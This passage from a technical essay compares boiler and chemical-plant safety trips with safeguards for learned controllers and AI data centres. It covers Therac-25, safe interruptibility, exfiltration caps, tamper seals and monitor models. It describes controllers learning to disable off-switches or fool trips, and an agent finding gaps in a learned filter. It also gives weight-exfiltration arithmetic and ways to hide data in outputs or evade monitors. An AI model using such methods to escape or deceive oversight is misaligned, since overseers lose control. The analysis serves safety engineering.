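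English data show a similar overall figure but a different pattern. The *Optimal Sprinkler Report* (2019) covers five years of fires up to March 2016 and puts operational reliability at 94 percent. Sprinklers did not operate at 1,316 fires, and fire services recorded a reason for 879 of them. Often the fire was outside the protected area or too small to set off a sprinkler. The system should have worked in only 57 cases, and only 18 systems had been turned off. Fire services recorded no reason for the other 437 fires, so the true reliability could be somewhat lower.

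Both sets of figures come from firefighters rather than sprinkler specialists. Neither can include fires that sprinklers put out before anyone called for help, which makes sprinklers look less reliable than they are. The American data also show that a longer shutdown path is less reliable. Dry-pipe systems, used where water might freeze, hold compressed air in the pipes until a sprinkler opens and a valve then lets the water in. They failed to operate 14 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for systems with water already in the pipes.

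Lives saved are harder to measure than reliability. In American homes, 8.3 people died per 1,000 fires without sprinklers and 0.9 per 1,000 with them, but homes with sprinklers probably differ in other ways, such as age. In factories and warehouses, the comparison shows no reduction in property damage. Bieber attributes this to owners installing sprinklers where they expect the worst fires, so that the protected buildings were more dangerous to begin with.

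When systems operated but did not control the fire, the water did not reach the fire in 48 percent of cases, and there was too little water in 30 percent. Bieber suggests that this often happens because a building's use has changed, such as when a hotel starts storing foam mattresses in a room that used to hold chairs. Inspecting pumps and valves would not reveal that problem. For systems that somebody has turned off, a cheap remedy is to monitor electrically whether the system is ready to operate. VdS, the German testing body that Bieber works for, has required this for years, while other rules at most make it optional.

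## Learned controllers above hardware trips in physical plant

Low water overheats a boiler's plate and lowers its float whether a fireman or a learned controller sets the feed valve. The boiler evidence therefore applies most directly to industrial plant, where a learned controller can make the minute-to-minute adjustments while the existing hardware trips stay in place underneath. One chemical plant in Japan has run part of its process this way for more than four years.

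### A distillation tower in Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber from butadiene, which it separates from other hydrocarbons by distillation. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how the company used a controller trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, to run one distillation tower. Conventional automation already ran most of the process, but operators were still adjusting two valves on this tower about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible.

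ENEOS and its supplier, Yokogawa, built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller there. If engineers found its behaviour hard to explain, they sent it back for more training. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. After that, the controller moved the valves itself. In January and February 2022 it ran the tower for 840 hours without an operator taking over and without any off-specification product. Yokogawa (2023) announced the controller's formal adoption after almost a year of field testing, during which it used about 40 percent less steam than manual control.

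Yokogawa sponsored the article, and the companies reported their own results. The 40 percent figure also compares learned control with people turning valves, so it provides little evidence that learned control beats a well-tuned conventional controller. ENEOS deliberately kept conventional controllers where they worked.

The plant's conventional alarms and interlocks remained active beneath the controller, and fixed rules limited what the controller could do. An interlock blocks an action or forces a shutdown under set conditions. Operators could also switch the controller off and return to the old system. Yoshiro Sakura, who manages production technology at ENEOS, said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Yokogawa took the same approach at the Fadhili gas plant.

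Four years without trouble is a good record, but too short to replace those barriers. If an event has not happened in *n* hours, we can be 95 percent confident that its rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. The first 840 hours therefore rule out only failures more frequent than one in 280 hours. Four years, or about 35,000 hours, rule out failures more frequent than one in 12,000 hours, or 16 months. Showing that a controller fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours would take 34 years without such a failure, with no retraining and no change in the plant. Control Global also doesn't report how often the interlocks acted, which would be better evidence about safety than the steam savings are.

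### Separate protection

IEC 61511, a companion to IEC 61508, is the main safety standard for chemical plants and refineries. It distinguishes the basic process control system, which runs the plant, from the safety instrumented system, the sensors, logic and valves that shut it down. Under the current edition, from 2016, an owner who does not build the control system to the full safety standard must make the safety system separate and independent enough that the control system cannot compromise it. There is no accepted way to qualify a large learned controller to that standard, so in practice its owner has to put the protection in a separate system.

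The rule allows some shared parts. IEC (2003), the first edition, covers the case where one sensor or valve serves both systems and its failure would create a demand, as with a float that works both the feed pump and the low-water cutoff. The owner may share such a part only after an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), a guide for plant owners, lists five reasons to keep protection separate from control. Separation reduces shared faults, leaves the owner free to change the control system, makes the protection easier to validate, improves security and reduces the analysis needed. The freedom to change the control system is especially valuable with a learned controller, because its owner may want to retrain it often. If the trip is separate, the owner doesn't have to prove after each retraining that it still works.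 Separation also greatly reduces the analysis, since nobody needs to understand how the controller works to show, for example, that a float opens a switch.

Suppliers have been integrating control and protection systems more closely. In the oldest arrangement, the two had separate processors, networks and engineering workstations, often from different manufacturers. Many newer plants put both on one network and configure them from one workstation, and a few run both on the same processor. The 61508 Association accepts that certified designs can keep the functions separate inside shared equipment, but warns that security risks grow with integration. A shared workstation is a particular concern with a learned controller, because anything that can write to the workstation may be able to change the trip settings.

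The 2016 edition also limits how much a risk analysis can rely on a control system. Unless the owner builds the system to the safety standard, the analysis may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. A protective function inside the control system can count for at most a tenfold reduction in risk. Both limits apply to conventional controllers, and there is no good reason to relax them for learned ones.

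The 2003 edition was even stricter about the protection itself. It required a formal assessment before an owner could use a general-purpose programmable device in a safety function of integrity level 2 based on the device's record elsewhere. The assessment had to show, among other things, that the device did not use artificial intelligence.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, offers newer guidance that deals with AI directly, though it sets no requirements. It classifies AI by how closely the software is involved in a safety function. Software that carries out the function needs the most scrutiny, and software that cannot affect it needs the least. Software that stays outside the function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often a trip is needed, falls in between. A learned controller above a cutoff belongs in this middle group even if the two share no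 wiring.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025 with eight other agencies, from seven countries in all. The voluntary guidance warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. It tells owners to provide a way back to conventional automation or manual control, and to set thresholds at which the plant reverts. It also advises them to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice.

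ENEOS let operators return to manual control but took them out of routine decisions. That is defensible where an independent trip covers the hazard, since an operator who approves a valve movement every 15 minutes is unlikely to catch much that the trip would miss. But the manual fallback is a weaker safeguard than it looks. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI erodes the skills operators need when it fails. ENEOS operators adjusted the tower about 35,000 times a year before the change, and they are likely to lose skill without that practice.

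### The Therac-25

The best-known case of a manufacturer removing hardware protection and relying on software is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the machine's history from lawsuits and government records. The Therac-20, its predecessor, had independent circuits to monitor the electron beam and mechanical interlocks to prevent unsafe settings. In the Therac-25, AECL gave much of that work to the computer and decided not to duplicate all the protective hardware.

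AECL left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, reasoning that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and gave no justification for the figure. Clinics installed eleven of the machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive radiation overdoses, and some of them died.

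One of the accidents happened in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron and quickly corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made in that time. Some parts of the machine then followed the old entry and others the new one, and Leveson and Turner found no software check that the settings matched. The patient was prescribed 180 rads but, according to later simulations, received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second, over an area about a centimetre across.

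The machine did trip, but an interlock took about 0.3 seconds to shut off the beam, which was far too slow. The console then showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units out of the 202 requested. It classed the event as a pause, so the operator could continue by pressing one key, as she was used to doing. She pressed it, and the beam hit the patient again as he was getting up from the table. He died five months later. Three weeks after the first accident, the same operator made and corrected the same typing error, and a second patient received a fatal overdose.

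Both weaknesses have counterparts in boilers. A low-water cutoff with a manual reset makes someone go to the boiler before it can restart, while the Therac-25 let the operator restart from another room, with the video monitor unplugged and the intercom broken. The dose reading was also most misleading when the danger was greatest because, as an AECL engineer later explained, the radiation had saturated the chambers that measured it. Like the blocked water glass on locomotive 1278, the display gave a plausible but wrong reading.

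The Therac-20 contained the same programming error as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, its fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started using the machine, sometimes three times a week. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, the physicist there, found that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings triggered the error. Independent circuits had kept the beam from turning on each time, and nobody was hurt.

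The same software error blew fuses on one machine and killed people on the other. The machines differed in other ways too, but accident records rarely allow a closer comparison. The blown fuses were also evidence of the error, but they protected patients so well that it remained a nuisance, and the Chicago centre had been replacing them since it bought the machine. If someone had investigated them earlier, AECL might have learned of the error before the accidents in Tyler.

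Engineers cannot read a learned controller line by line, as they could in principle have read the Therac-25's software, which a programmer wrote by hand. This strengthens the case for putting hardware beneath a learned controller. AECL repeatedly fixed individual faults without making the machine safe, and Leveson and Turner concluded that "there will always be another bug". In 1987 AECL recalled the machines for changes that included hardware safeguards against software errors. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where manufacturers still used hardware backups, software often controlled them.

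### Run-time assurance

Stopping is not always safe. An aircraft can't stop in the air, and a hospital may depend on its boiler in winter. For such cases engineers have developed run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks a controller that nobody can fully verify and switches to a simpler, verified one when the plant gets close to a limit. The F-16 fighter has a system of this kind that takes over from the pilot. When it predicts a crash into the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control.

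The monitor has to switch while the backup can still succeed. Suppose that a boiler's water can fall by at most *v* inches a minute, that the monitor checks the level every *d* minutes, and that the backup controller needs *r* minutes to open the feed valve and stop the fall. If the cutoff trips at level *h*ₜ, the monitor must hand over at a level of at least

*h*ₛ = *h*ₜ + *v*(*d* + *r*)

If the water falls an inch a minute, the monitor checks it every half minute, and the feed takes a minute and a half to work, the handover level is two inches above the trip. Verifying the backup means proving that it will keep the water above *h*ₜ from any state in which the monitor might switch to it, which is realistic for a controller with two tuned constants.

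The proof assumes that the feed pump and level sensor work. If the pump has failed, the backup controller opens a valve on an empty pipe and the water level keeps falling. If the sensor has stuck, the monitor never switches to the backup controller. A low-water cutoff with its own sensor would still stop the fire in either case.

Run-time assurance therefore works best as an extra layer above the trip. It handles most of the learned controller's mistakes while keeping the plant in production, so fewer demands reach the trip. The fixed limits at ENEOS are a simpler version of the same idea, restricting what the controller can do instead of replacing it.

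The learned controller may come to depend on the backup. If it keeps earning reward while the backup rescues the plant, it loses no reward by running down to the handover level. Designers can avoid this by penalizing the controller for each handover, but that raises the question of what a controller learns from being overruled.

### Learning from interruptions

Unlike the Therac-20's software, which stayed the same however many fuses it blew, a controller that keeps learning may change each time something stops it. Orseau and Armstrong studied this effect in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, using the example of a warehouse robot. The robot receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. This lowers the average reward for going out to about 0.5, so the robot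 learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended. Orseau and Armstrong's larger worry was that an agent might learn to avoid interruptions by disabling the off-switch.

Whether this happens depends on a detail of the learning rule. Many reinforcement learning programs keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, the program earns a reward *r*, arrives in a new state *s*′ and moves its estimate towards a target. Two standard methods use different targets:

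Q-learning: *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), taking the best action *a*′ available in the new state

Sarsa: *r* + *γ* *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), taking the action *a*′ that the program actually performs next

The factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an interruption forces the program to take a poor action in *s*′. Sarsa includes that action in its estimate and so lowers the value of the action that led to *s*′. Q-learning uses the best available action in *s*′, whether or not the program took it, so the interruption does not change the target.

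Orseau and Armstrong give an example with a discount factor of *γ* = 0.5. A program can stay in a first state and earn 0.9 a step, or move to a second state and earn 1 a step. In the second state, interruptions force it at least half the time to take an action that earns nothing and returns it to the first state. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. With interruptions, moving is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to avoid the second state, while Q-learning still learns that moving is best.

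Orseau and Armstrong call Q-learning safely interruptible for this reason. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates the condition as a requirement that the expected value of what the agent eventually learns be the same whether or not anyone interrupts its training. Orseau and Armstrong also showed that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. During an interruption, the modified algorithm updates its estimate with an action it would have chosen itself instead of the one forced on it.

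The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a finite number of states, which the program revisits for ever. They also require some interruptions to fail at first, with the chance of success rising towards certainty, whereas a cutoff should work every time. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly and are now widely used.

A more basic difference is that their interruptions change only the agent's actions, while a boiler trip changes the plant, because the fire goes out and production stops for hours. The lost production lowers the controller's ordinary reward, so even Q-learning will learn from it.

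For a boiler, learning from trips is partly good because it gives the controller an incentive to keep the water well above the trip level. The same incentive would favour defeating the cutoff, if any available action did so. A controller that ignored trips would have no incentive to do either.

A controller that can move only a feed valve and a burner can't fit a jumper wire, but it might still find a subtler way to defeat the low-water trip. When the pressure in a boiler drops suddenly, steam bubbles in the water expand and the level rises for a while, even though the amount of water hasn't changed. A controller that varied the firing in the right rhythm could, in principle, keep the trip's float up when the boiler has too little water. Training could produce this behavior without anyone intending it, if the controller happened on a firing pattern that led to fewer trips.

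In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders and colleagues trained an agent to play a computer game under a learned filter that blocked catastrophic actions, and the agent similarly found situations in which the filter failed. A float is much harder to defeat than a learned filter, and a plug that responds to the temperature of the plate is harder still, because the only way to keep it from melting is to keep the metal around it cool. This is a reason to choose a trigger variable as close as possible to the damage.

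### Forty dollars an hour

A controller that never fools a cutoff can still undermine it by triggering it more often. Suppose a boiler runs slightly more efficiently with less water, so that running close to the low-water limit earns an extra $40 an hour, and each trip costs $20,000 in lost production. The extra earnings cover one trip every 500 hours, so running close to the limit is profitable if it causes fewer trips than that.

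One trip in 500 hours is about 17 a year. A controller that tripped that often would gain nothing, so a well-trained one would trip less often. At one trip in 1,000 hours, the plant gains $20 an hour, or about $175,000 a year, and the cutoff has to act nearly nine times a year. If a careful human crew used to trip it once in ten years, demands on the cutoff have risen almost ninetyfold, but it is no more reliable than before.

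The demand-rate formula gives the effect on safety. For a device that develops 0.1 hidden faults a year, the average time between accidents in which the boiler overheats unprotected would be:

| Testing | One demand in ten years | One demand in 500 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | about 200 years | about 11 years |
| Weekly | about 10,000 years | about 66 years |

Weekly testing still helps a great deal, but at the break-even point a boiler with weekly tests is less safe than one with yearly tests and a careful crew. Until the cutoff first failed, the plant's accounts would show only a higher profit and a cutoff that had worked every time.

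People make the same trade, as the engineer of locomotive 1278 did when he ran with low water, but a fireman who grows careless because he has a plug still risks his job and his life. A learned controller responds only to the penalties included in its reward, and it can keep exploring the limit for longer than any fireman would.

Learned control doesn't have to increase demands on the trip. If a learned controller halves the fluctuations in water level, the owner can keep the same average level and have far fewer trips, or move the average halfway to the limit and have about as many trips as before. Process engineers routinely choose the second option because it is more profitable. Whether learned control makes a boiler safer therefore depends largely on which option its owner chooses.

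### Keeping demands rare

The most direct remedy is to charge the controller the full cost of a demand. The $20,000 in the example covers only the lost production when the cutoff works. If the cutoff fails on one demand in 100 and an explosion costs $20 million, each demand adds $200,000 in expected accident costs. At the full cost of $220,000, running close to the limit pays only if it causes less than one trip in 5,500 hours, or about seven and a half months. With a device that fails one time in 20, as a fusible plug might, the break-even interval is about three years.

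Engineers have to add the penalty for low water by hand, because a controller would need a great many explosions to learn it from experience. The penalty also has to apply in the simulator where controllers like the one at ENEOS are trained, because a controller will learn to disregard low water if it has no consequences there.

It is better to penalize a learned controller for low water than for trips. A controller penalized for trips can avoid the penalty by blocking them, but that doesn't add water to the boiler. A low-water penalty also starts before the cutoff acts, so the controller can learn from hundreds of mildly low readings instead of a few shutdowns. The penalty should be based on a level sensor whose readings the controller has little ability to distort.

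It is hard to put a monetary value on an accident that may kill someone, so an owner may prefer to cap the number of demands on the trip, regardless of profit. One a year is a natural choice because it is the upper limit for low-demand operation in IEC 61508.

Trips alone are poor evidence for enforcing a ceiling on the trip rate, because at one trip a year an owner could take years to notice that the rate had doubled. Near-trips are more common. If the water normally comes within an inch of the trip level 50 times a year, the owner would probably notice a doubling within two or three months. An alarm on that count could return the boiler to its conventional controller, which would be one way to apply the thresholds that CISA recommends. IEC already requires owners to monitor the causes of demands and of false trips. The blown fuses in Chicago show what an owner can miss by recording only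 that the protection worked.

Retraining needs limits as well. A note in the 2003 edition says that owners should review changes to the control system for their effect on the nature and frequency of demands, and the 2016 edition keeps a similar note. The note was probably written with new valves and altered settings in mind, but a retrained controller is just as much of a change. An owner can freeze the controller between reviews, run each new version through the same simulated upsets as the old one, and compare how often each reaches the trip level. A controller that learns continuously in service would change before such a review could be finished, which is a good reason not to use one above a cutoff whose safety rating assumes rare demands.

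### Damage within the limits

Even a perfect low-water cutoff protects against only one hazard. A controller could save fuel by raising and lowering the fire many times an hour, and the repeated heating and cooling would eventually crack the metal even if the water stayed at the proper level. It could save on water treatment or flushing, letting scale build up on the plate. In a distillation tower, a controller could hold every temperature and level within limits and still send impure product to the next unit. A radiation machine can deliver the correct dose to the wrong part of the body.

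Owners can add trips for some of these hazards, but each added trip will cause some spurious shutdowns, and someone has to identify the hazard first. Engineers usually draw up the list with conventional controllers and human operators in mind. A learned controller may combine individually acceptable settings in ways no operator would have tried. CISA says that adding AI to a plant inevitably creates new failure states, and tells owners to revise their safety procedures to include them. For a learned controller, that means redoing the hazard analysis instead of assuming the old trips still cover every important hazard.

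Each emergency shutdown, or trip, cools the boiler quickly and strains the metal, so a controller that causes nine trips a year shortens the boiler's life even if the cutoff never fails.

Boilers are well suited to hardware trips. Engineers have learned from two centuries of accidents most of the ways a boiler can hurt someone, and the most urgent ones, such as low water, high pressure and a lost flame, each have a physical sign that a simple instrument can detect.

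## What a cutoff for AI data centres could measure

Ordinary trips protect an AI data centre well against physical hazards such as fire and failed cooling. But the harm that a large AI model might do usually happens outside the data centre. A model could write instructions for making a weapon, insert a flaw into a program or break into another company's computers. All of this leaves the building as text or code, and producing it heats the machines no more than producing harmless output does.

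A fusible plug can rely on the plate's temperature, which rises before low water does its damage. A data-centre cutoff needs a quantity that changes just as dependably before the harm is done. These are the main candidates:

| Trigger variable | Harm it tracks | Can it act without software? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip temperature | Heat damage to the chip | Yes | Everything the model does |
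| Power draw | Large unauthorised computing jobs | Only as a simple limit | Small jobs and misuse of permitted ones |
| Volume of outbound data | Theft of the model | Yes, with a slow link | Harmful text and short commands |
| Time since last permission | Running on without approval | Only the timing | Harm before the time runs out |
| Loss of a monitoring signal | Running unsupervised | Yes | Harm while the signal is healthy |
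| Physical tampering | Attacks on the hardware | Yes | Attacks over the network |

### Heat and power

Accelerators, the specialised chips that do most AI computing, already have a thermal cutoff. If sensors on the chip detect that it is too hot, it slows down to produce less heat. If it still reaches a second limit, typically around 90 °C or somewhat higher, a hardware circuit shuts it down without waiting for the operating system. The shutdown has to be quick because an accelerator that loses its cooling can overheat in seconds, whereas a crown sheet takes minutes. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) puts the heat from one Nvidia B200 accelerator at up to 1,200 watts. If the coolant stopped, that would warm a half-kilogram copper cooling plate by about 6 °C a second.

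The thermal cutoff protects the chip but gives no information about the model's behaviour. At a steady load, the chip's temperature is

*T* = *T*ᶜ + *RP*

where *T*ᶜ is the coolant temperature, *P* is the power in watts and *R* is the number of degrees that the cooling system lets the chip warm up per watt. What the model is writing can affect the temperature only through *P*, and it makes very little difference there. An accelerator spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers, and it does much the same multiplications for a bread recipe as for a nerve agent. The power does vary slightly with the numbers themselves, but a busy server handles many users' requests at once, which would bury any difference due to one of them.

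Power draw is better evidence of how much computing is happening. It might expose a large training run at a site permitted only to serve users. Petrie and Aarne like it because an operator would struggle to falsify it without altering the hardware, and they suggest that its pattern over time could help identify the type of work. A prototype already takes high-resolution power readings.

The patterns overlap, though. When a language model answers a request, it first processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, as training does. It then writes the reply piece by piece, and the chip spends more time waiting for data from memory. A service that processes many long documents could therefore look a lot like a training run. Someone hiding a training run could also slow it down or add pointless calculations to disguise the pattern.

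A circuit breaker can enforce a limit on total power without software, but distinguishing between kinds of work takes a processor and probably a trained classifier. Small jobs would be hard to identify even with a perfect classifier. Eight accelerators at 1,200 watts each draw about 10 kilowatts, or 0.01 percent of the load at a 100-megawatt site, and a server of that size could run an agent capable of serious harm.

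### Data leaving the site

A model's weights are its parameters, stored as a file. Anyone who steals them can run the model elsewhere without its safeguards, and no cutoff at the original site will affect the copy. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its weights as multi-terabyte, while a model's replies are mostly short text. This difference in size makes the volume of outbound data the most promising physical trigger.

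Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker can't have stolen more than that, whatever the method. The limit applies to a hacker, a dishonest employee and a model trying to copy itself, and nobody has to understand the model to enforce it.

The time needed to send a file is its size divided by the rate. One terabyte is a million megabytes, so at 1 megabyte a second (MB/s) it takes a million seconds, or 11.6 days. But a public service has to send replies to its users. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words averaging about 4 bytes. A service that sends a million tokens a second needs about 4 MB/s, and with a cap at that rate, a terabyte of model weights could be sent out in 2.9 days.

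An attacker who took over the whole connection would send no more data than the service does on a busy day, so nobody could detect the theft from volume alone. Attackers can also round the weights, which developers often store in 16 bits each, to 4 bits. This cuts the file to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality, and the theft could then be finished in 17 hours under the same cap.

| Situation | Outbound rate | Time for the weights to leave |
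|---|---|---|
| Cap of 1 MB/s | 1 MB/s | 11.6 days |
| Public service sending plain text | 4 MB/s | 2.9 days |
| The same, with weights rounded to 4 bits | 4 MB/s | 17 hours |
| Public service sending compressed text | about 0.2 MB/s | about 2 months |
| Internal use with a very low cap | 0.01 MB/s | about 3 years |

The fourth row relies on the defender's main advantage, which is that text compresses better than weights. A small language model can predict much of a larger one's output, so the sender only has to send the parts the small model fails to predict. Rinberg and colleagues compressed replies from real chatbot conversations to about 9 percent of their size, or less than 0.2 bytes a token. The receiving computer has to run an identical copy of the small model, and even tiny numerical differences between the two machines can garble the rest of a message.

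They also tried a more extreme method, in which a weaker model asked a stronger one ten yes-or-no questions about a problem, so only ten bits had to leave the stronger model's site. On easier tests, the weaker model then solved 23 to 72 percent of the problems that only stronger models had solved before, and on harder tests it solved 7 to 38 percent. Much of this gain came from the questioning itself, since on the easier tests the weaker model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions. Still, the experiment suggests that a powerful model could be useful behind a very tight cap. It also shows the limit of any cap, because harmful help can fit in a few bits too.

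Another defence is to check the model's replies. An attacker inside the system could hide weights in normal-looking text by influencing which tokens the model chooses. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make this much harder. A language model uses random numbers to choose among likely tokens, and software generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed. A separate, trusted server can rerun the model with the same seed and check that it makes the same choices. Small numerical differences between machines still let an attacker hide a little data, but in a test on a model with 30 billion parameters, this was less than 0.5 percent of what the attacker could otherwise have sent.

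They estimate that this would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200 at a service that sends 1,000 gigabytes a day. The paper gives two false-positive rates, below 1 percent in the abstract and 0.01 percent in the main text. A million checks would produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second. The method also needs a second server running the model, so it is not a passive device.

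### Outbound limits in practice

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" limits the company had introduced on how fast data could leave the systems holding its model weights. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise compromised its systems. An early benefit was that Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving and why. By the summer of 2026, its computing clusters blocked all outbound traffic by default, so data could leave only over allowed connections, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

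Blocking by default is a good rule, but people can misconfigure the software that enforces it. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which aims to protect AI companies against the most capable state attackers, calls for hardware to enforce the cap. It puts the weights in an isolated enclave with a physical limit on outbound data, which would hold even if nobody noticed a theft. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives.

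A slow link is about as close as a data centre can get to a passive device, because a cable and port that cannot carry more than 1 MB/s need no sensor or decision to enforce that limit. But the link never trips, so it slows a theft without stopping it. Somebody still has to notice the theft within 11.6 days, or a separate counter has to disconnect the link after a set number of bytes.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their cap works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave, and they have not yet settled on a limit. The condition is easiest to meet in the case they care most about, a company using its best model for its own research, because the company can keep most of the output inside the enclave and send out only short results. At 10 kilobytes a second, a terabyte of weights would take about three years to leave, and by then the model would probably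 be out of date.

Splitting a service across several sites can slow a theft or speed it up. If ten sites share the million tokens a second, each needs only 0.4 MB/s, and a thief with access to one site needs 29 days. A thief with access to all ten can take a tenth of the file from each and finish in 2.9 days, as before. If the company gave every site the full 4 MB/s, a thief with access to all ten would need only seven hours.

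A network limit does not stop someone who has physical access to the machines. *CloakLM* (2026) describes how an attacker could attach a device to the connections inside a server and reconstruct the weights from the data passing through, without touching the server's software. Some secrets are also too small for a cap to protect. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect research ideas as well as weights, and a valuable idea might fit on a page. A 2,000-token set of harmful instructions takes up 8 kilobytes at 4 bytes a token, and the public service in the example could send it in 2 milliseconds.

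### Clocks, signals and seals

The simplest trigger that does not measure the model's activity is a clock that stops the chips unless somebody renews their permission to run, as in licence-based chip designs. It responds to a loss of approval, whether or not the model is doing anything wrong.

A shorter renewal interval lets people stop harm sooner but makes the chips more vulnerable to outages. If harm starts at a random time and people respond by withholding the next renewal, the harm continues for half the interval on average. That is about two weeks for a monthly permission and half an hour for an hourly one. But with hourly permissions, a fault of an hour or more in the renewal service would stop every chip that depends on it. A simple electronic counter can measure the time, but checking that a permission is genuine takes cryptography and therefore a processor. The clock also needs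 protection, because an attacker who can slow it down can extend the permission. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a proposal for tamper-proof AI chips, puts the clock under the same protection as the rest of the device.

A cutoff could also trip when a regular signal stops. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" message and that people investigate any accelerator that stops sending it. A stricter version would stop the accelerator automatically, which a relay held closed by the signal could do without software. This would apply de-energise-to-trip wiring to supervision, much like the British rule for unattended boilers.

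Most missing signals would have innocent causes. If each of 10,000 accelerators lost its signal by accident once in ten years, the site would have about three false alarms a day. That is tolerable if each alarm stops one server, but not if it stops the whole site. An attacker could also fake an "all OK" by recording the signal and replaying it, much as a jumper wire imitates a closed switch, and a model can do a lot of harm without disturbing the signal.

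Of these triggers, physical tampering is the easiest to distinguish from normal operation, because nobody should be drilling into a running accelerator. Petrie and Aarne describe enclosures with a fine wire mesh in the walls. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical resistance, and a circuit can respond within milliseconds. Another design derives a secret key from the enclosure's electrical properties, so damage destroys the key. This design needs no battery, but regenerating the key may take seconds, which could be too slow against some attacks.

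Repairs are the main source of overlap. If each accelerator needed attention once in ten years, technicians would have to open a sealed rack of 72 about seven times a year. False trips could also be very expensive. The flexHEG proposal includes a circuit that uses power to hold back a self-destruct charge, so that cutting the power destroys the chip. This protects against an attacker who unplugs the device, but a flat battery would also destroy the chip. Petrie and Aarne think that state attackers could probably defeat the best current enclosures. Even a perfect enclosure would not stop a model from misbehaving over an authorised connection.

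### Monitors that read what the model does

A cutoff that responds to a model's behaviour needs something that can interpret that behaviour, and AI companies already use other models for this. In 2025 Anthropic deployed classifiers that check messages to and from its strongest model and block a narrow range of material about biological weapons. Anthropic called false positives "inevitable". By August 2026 it had added a classifier to its security tests that works much like a trip. If a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

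These monitors use the right trigger variable, but they are learned themselves. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes tests of a supervisor model that looks for harmful actions by the company's coding agents. The supervisor caught 91 percent of 187 artificial work sessions containing subtle attacks, 98 percent of 46 attacks from one group of outside researchers, and all 37 from another. Treated as a protective device, it had a probability of failure on demand of about 0.09 in the largest test, close to the worst estimate for a fusible plug. Catching all 37 attacks in the smallest test is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 8 percent.

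The tests measured only what happens when the supervisor checks an attack. In practice, the supervisor ran on at least 10 percent of code edits and commands for more than 90 percent of employees, although each check also covered the earlier steps in the session. Older models generated much of the test material, and a newer model trying to avoid detection might be harder to catch.

The supervisor raised about 10,000 alarms a week, or one a minute. Another model removed common false positives, a third summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. A monitor with so many false alarms could not be allowed to shut down a data centre, but it could reasonably stop a single task, which is easy to restart. Anthropic's newer classifier stops single tasks in its tests.

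Common-cause failure is also a risk. The supervisor was Claude Opus 4.5, and one of the models it monitored was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic described as only moderately different. Two models from one developer, trained in similar ways, may well share some blind spots. A power meter doesn't have those blind spots, but it can't recognise an attack. Training a model against a monitor may also teach it to avoid detection instead of avoiding the harm. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses during training to reduce that incentive.

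People weaken these monitors too. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false positives, which left the tasks in use for longer. A monitor can also be missing altogether, like a boiler's fusible plug that has been replaced with a cast-iron one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a case.

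A simple trip could help catch a missing monitor. The equipment that releases a model's replies could require a fresh signal from the classifier for each one. If the classifier were off, the service would stop and somebody would find out within minutes. The trip would only need to confirm that the classifier had judged the text, without judging it itself. The trip and the filters would need separate controls, because the trip would fail if the setting that turned off the filters also exempted those conversations from it.

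### Making room for a margin

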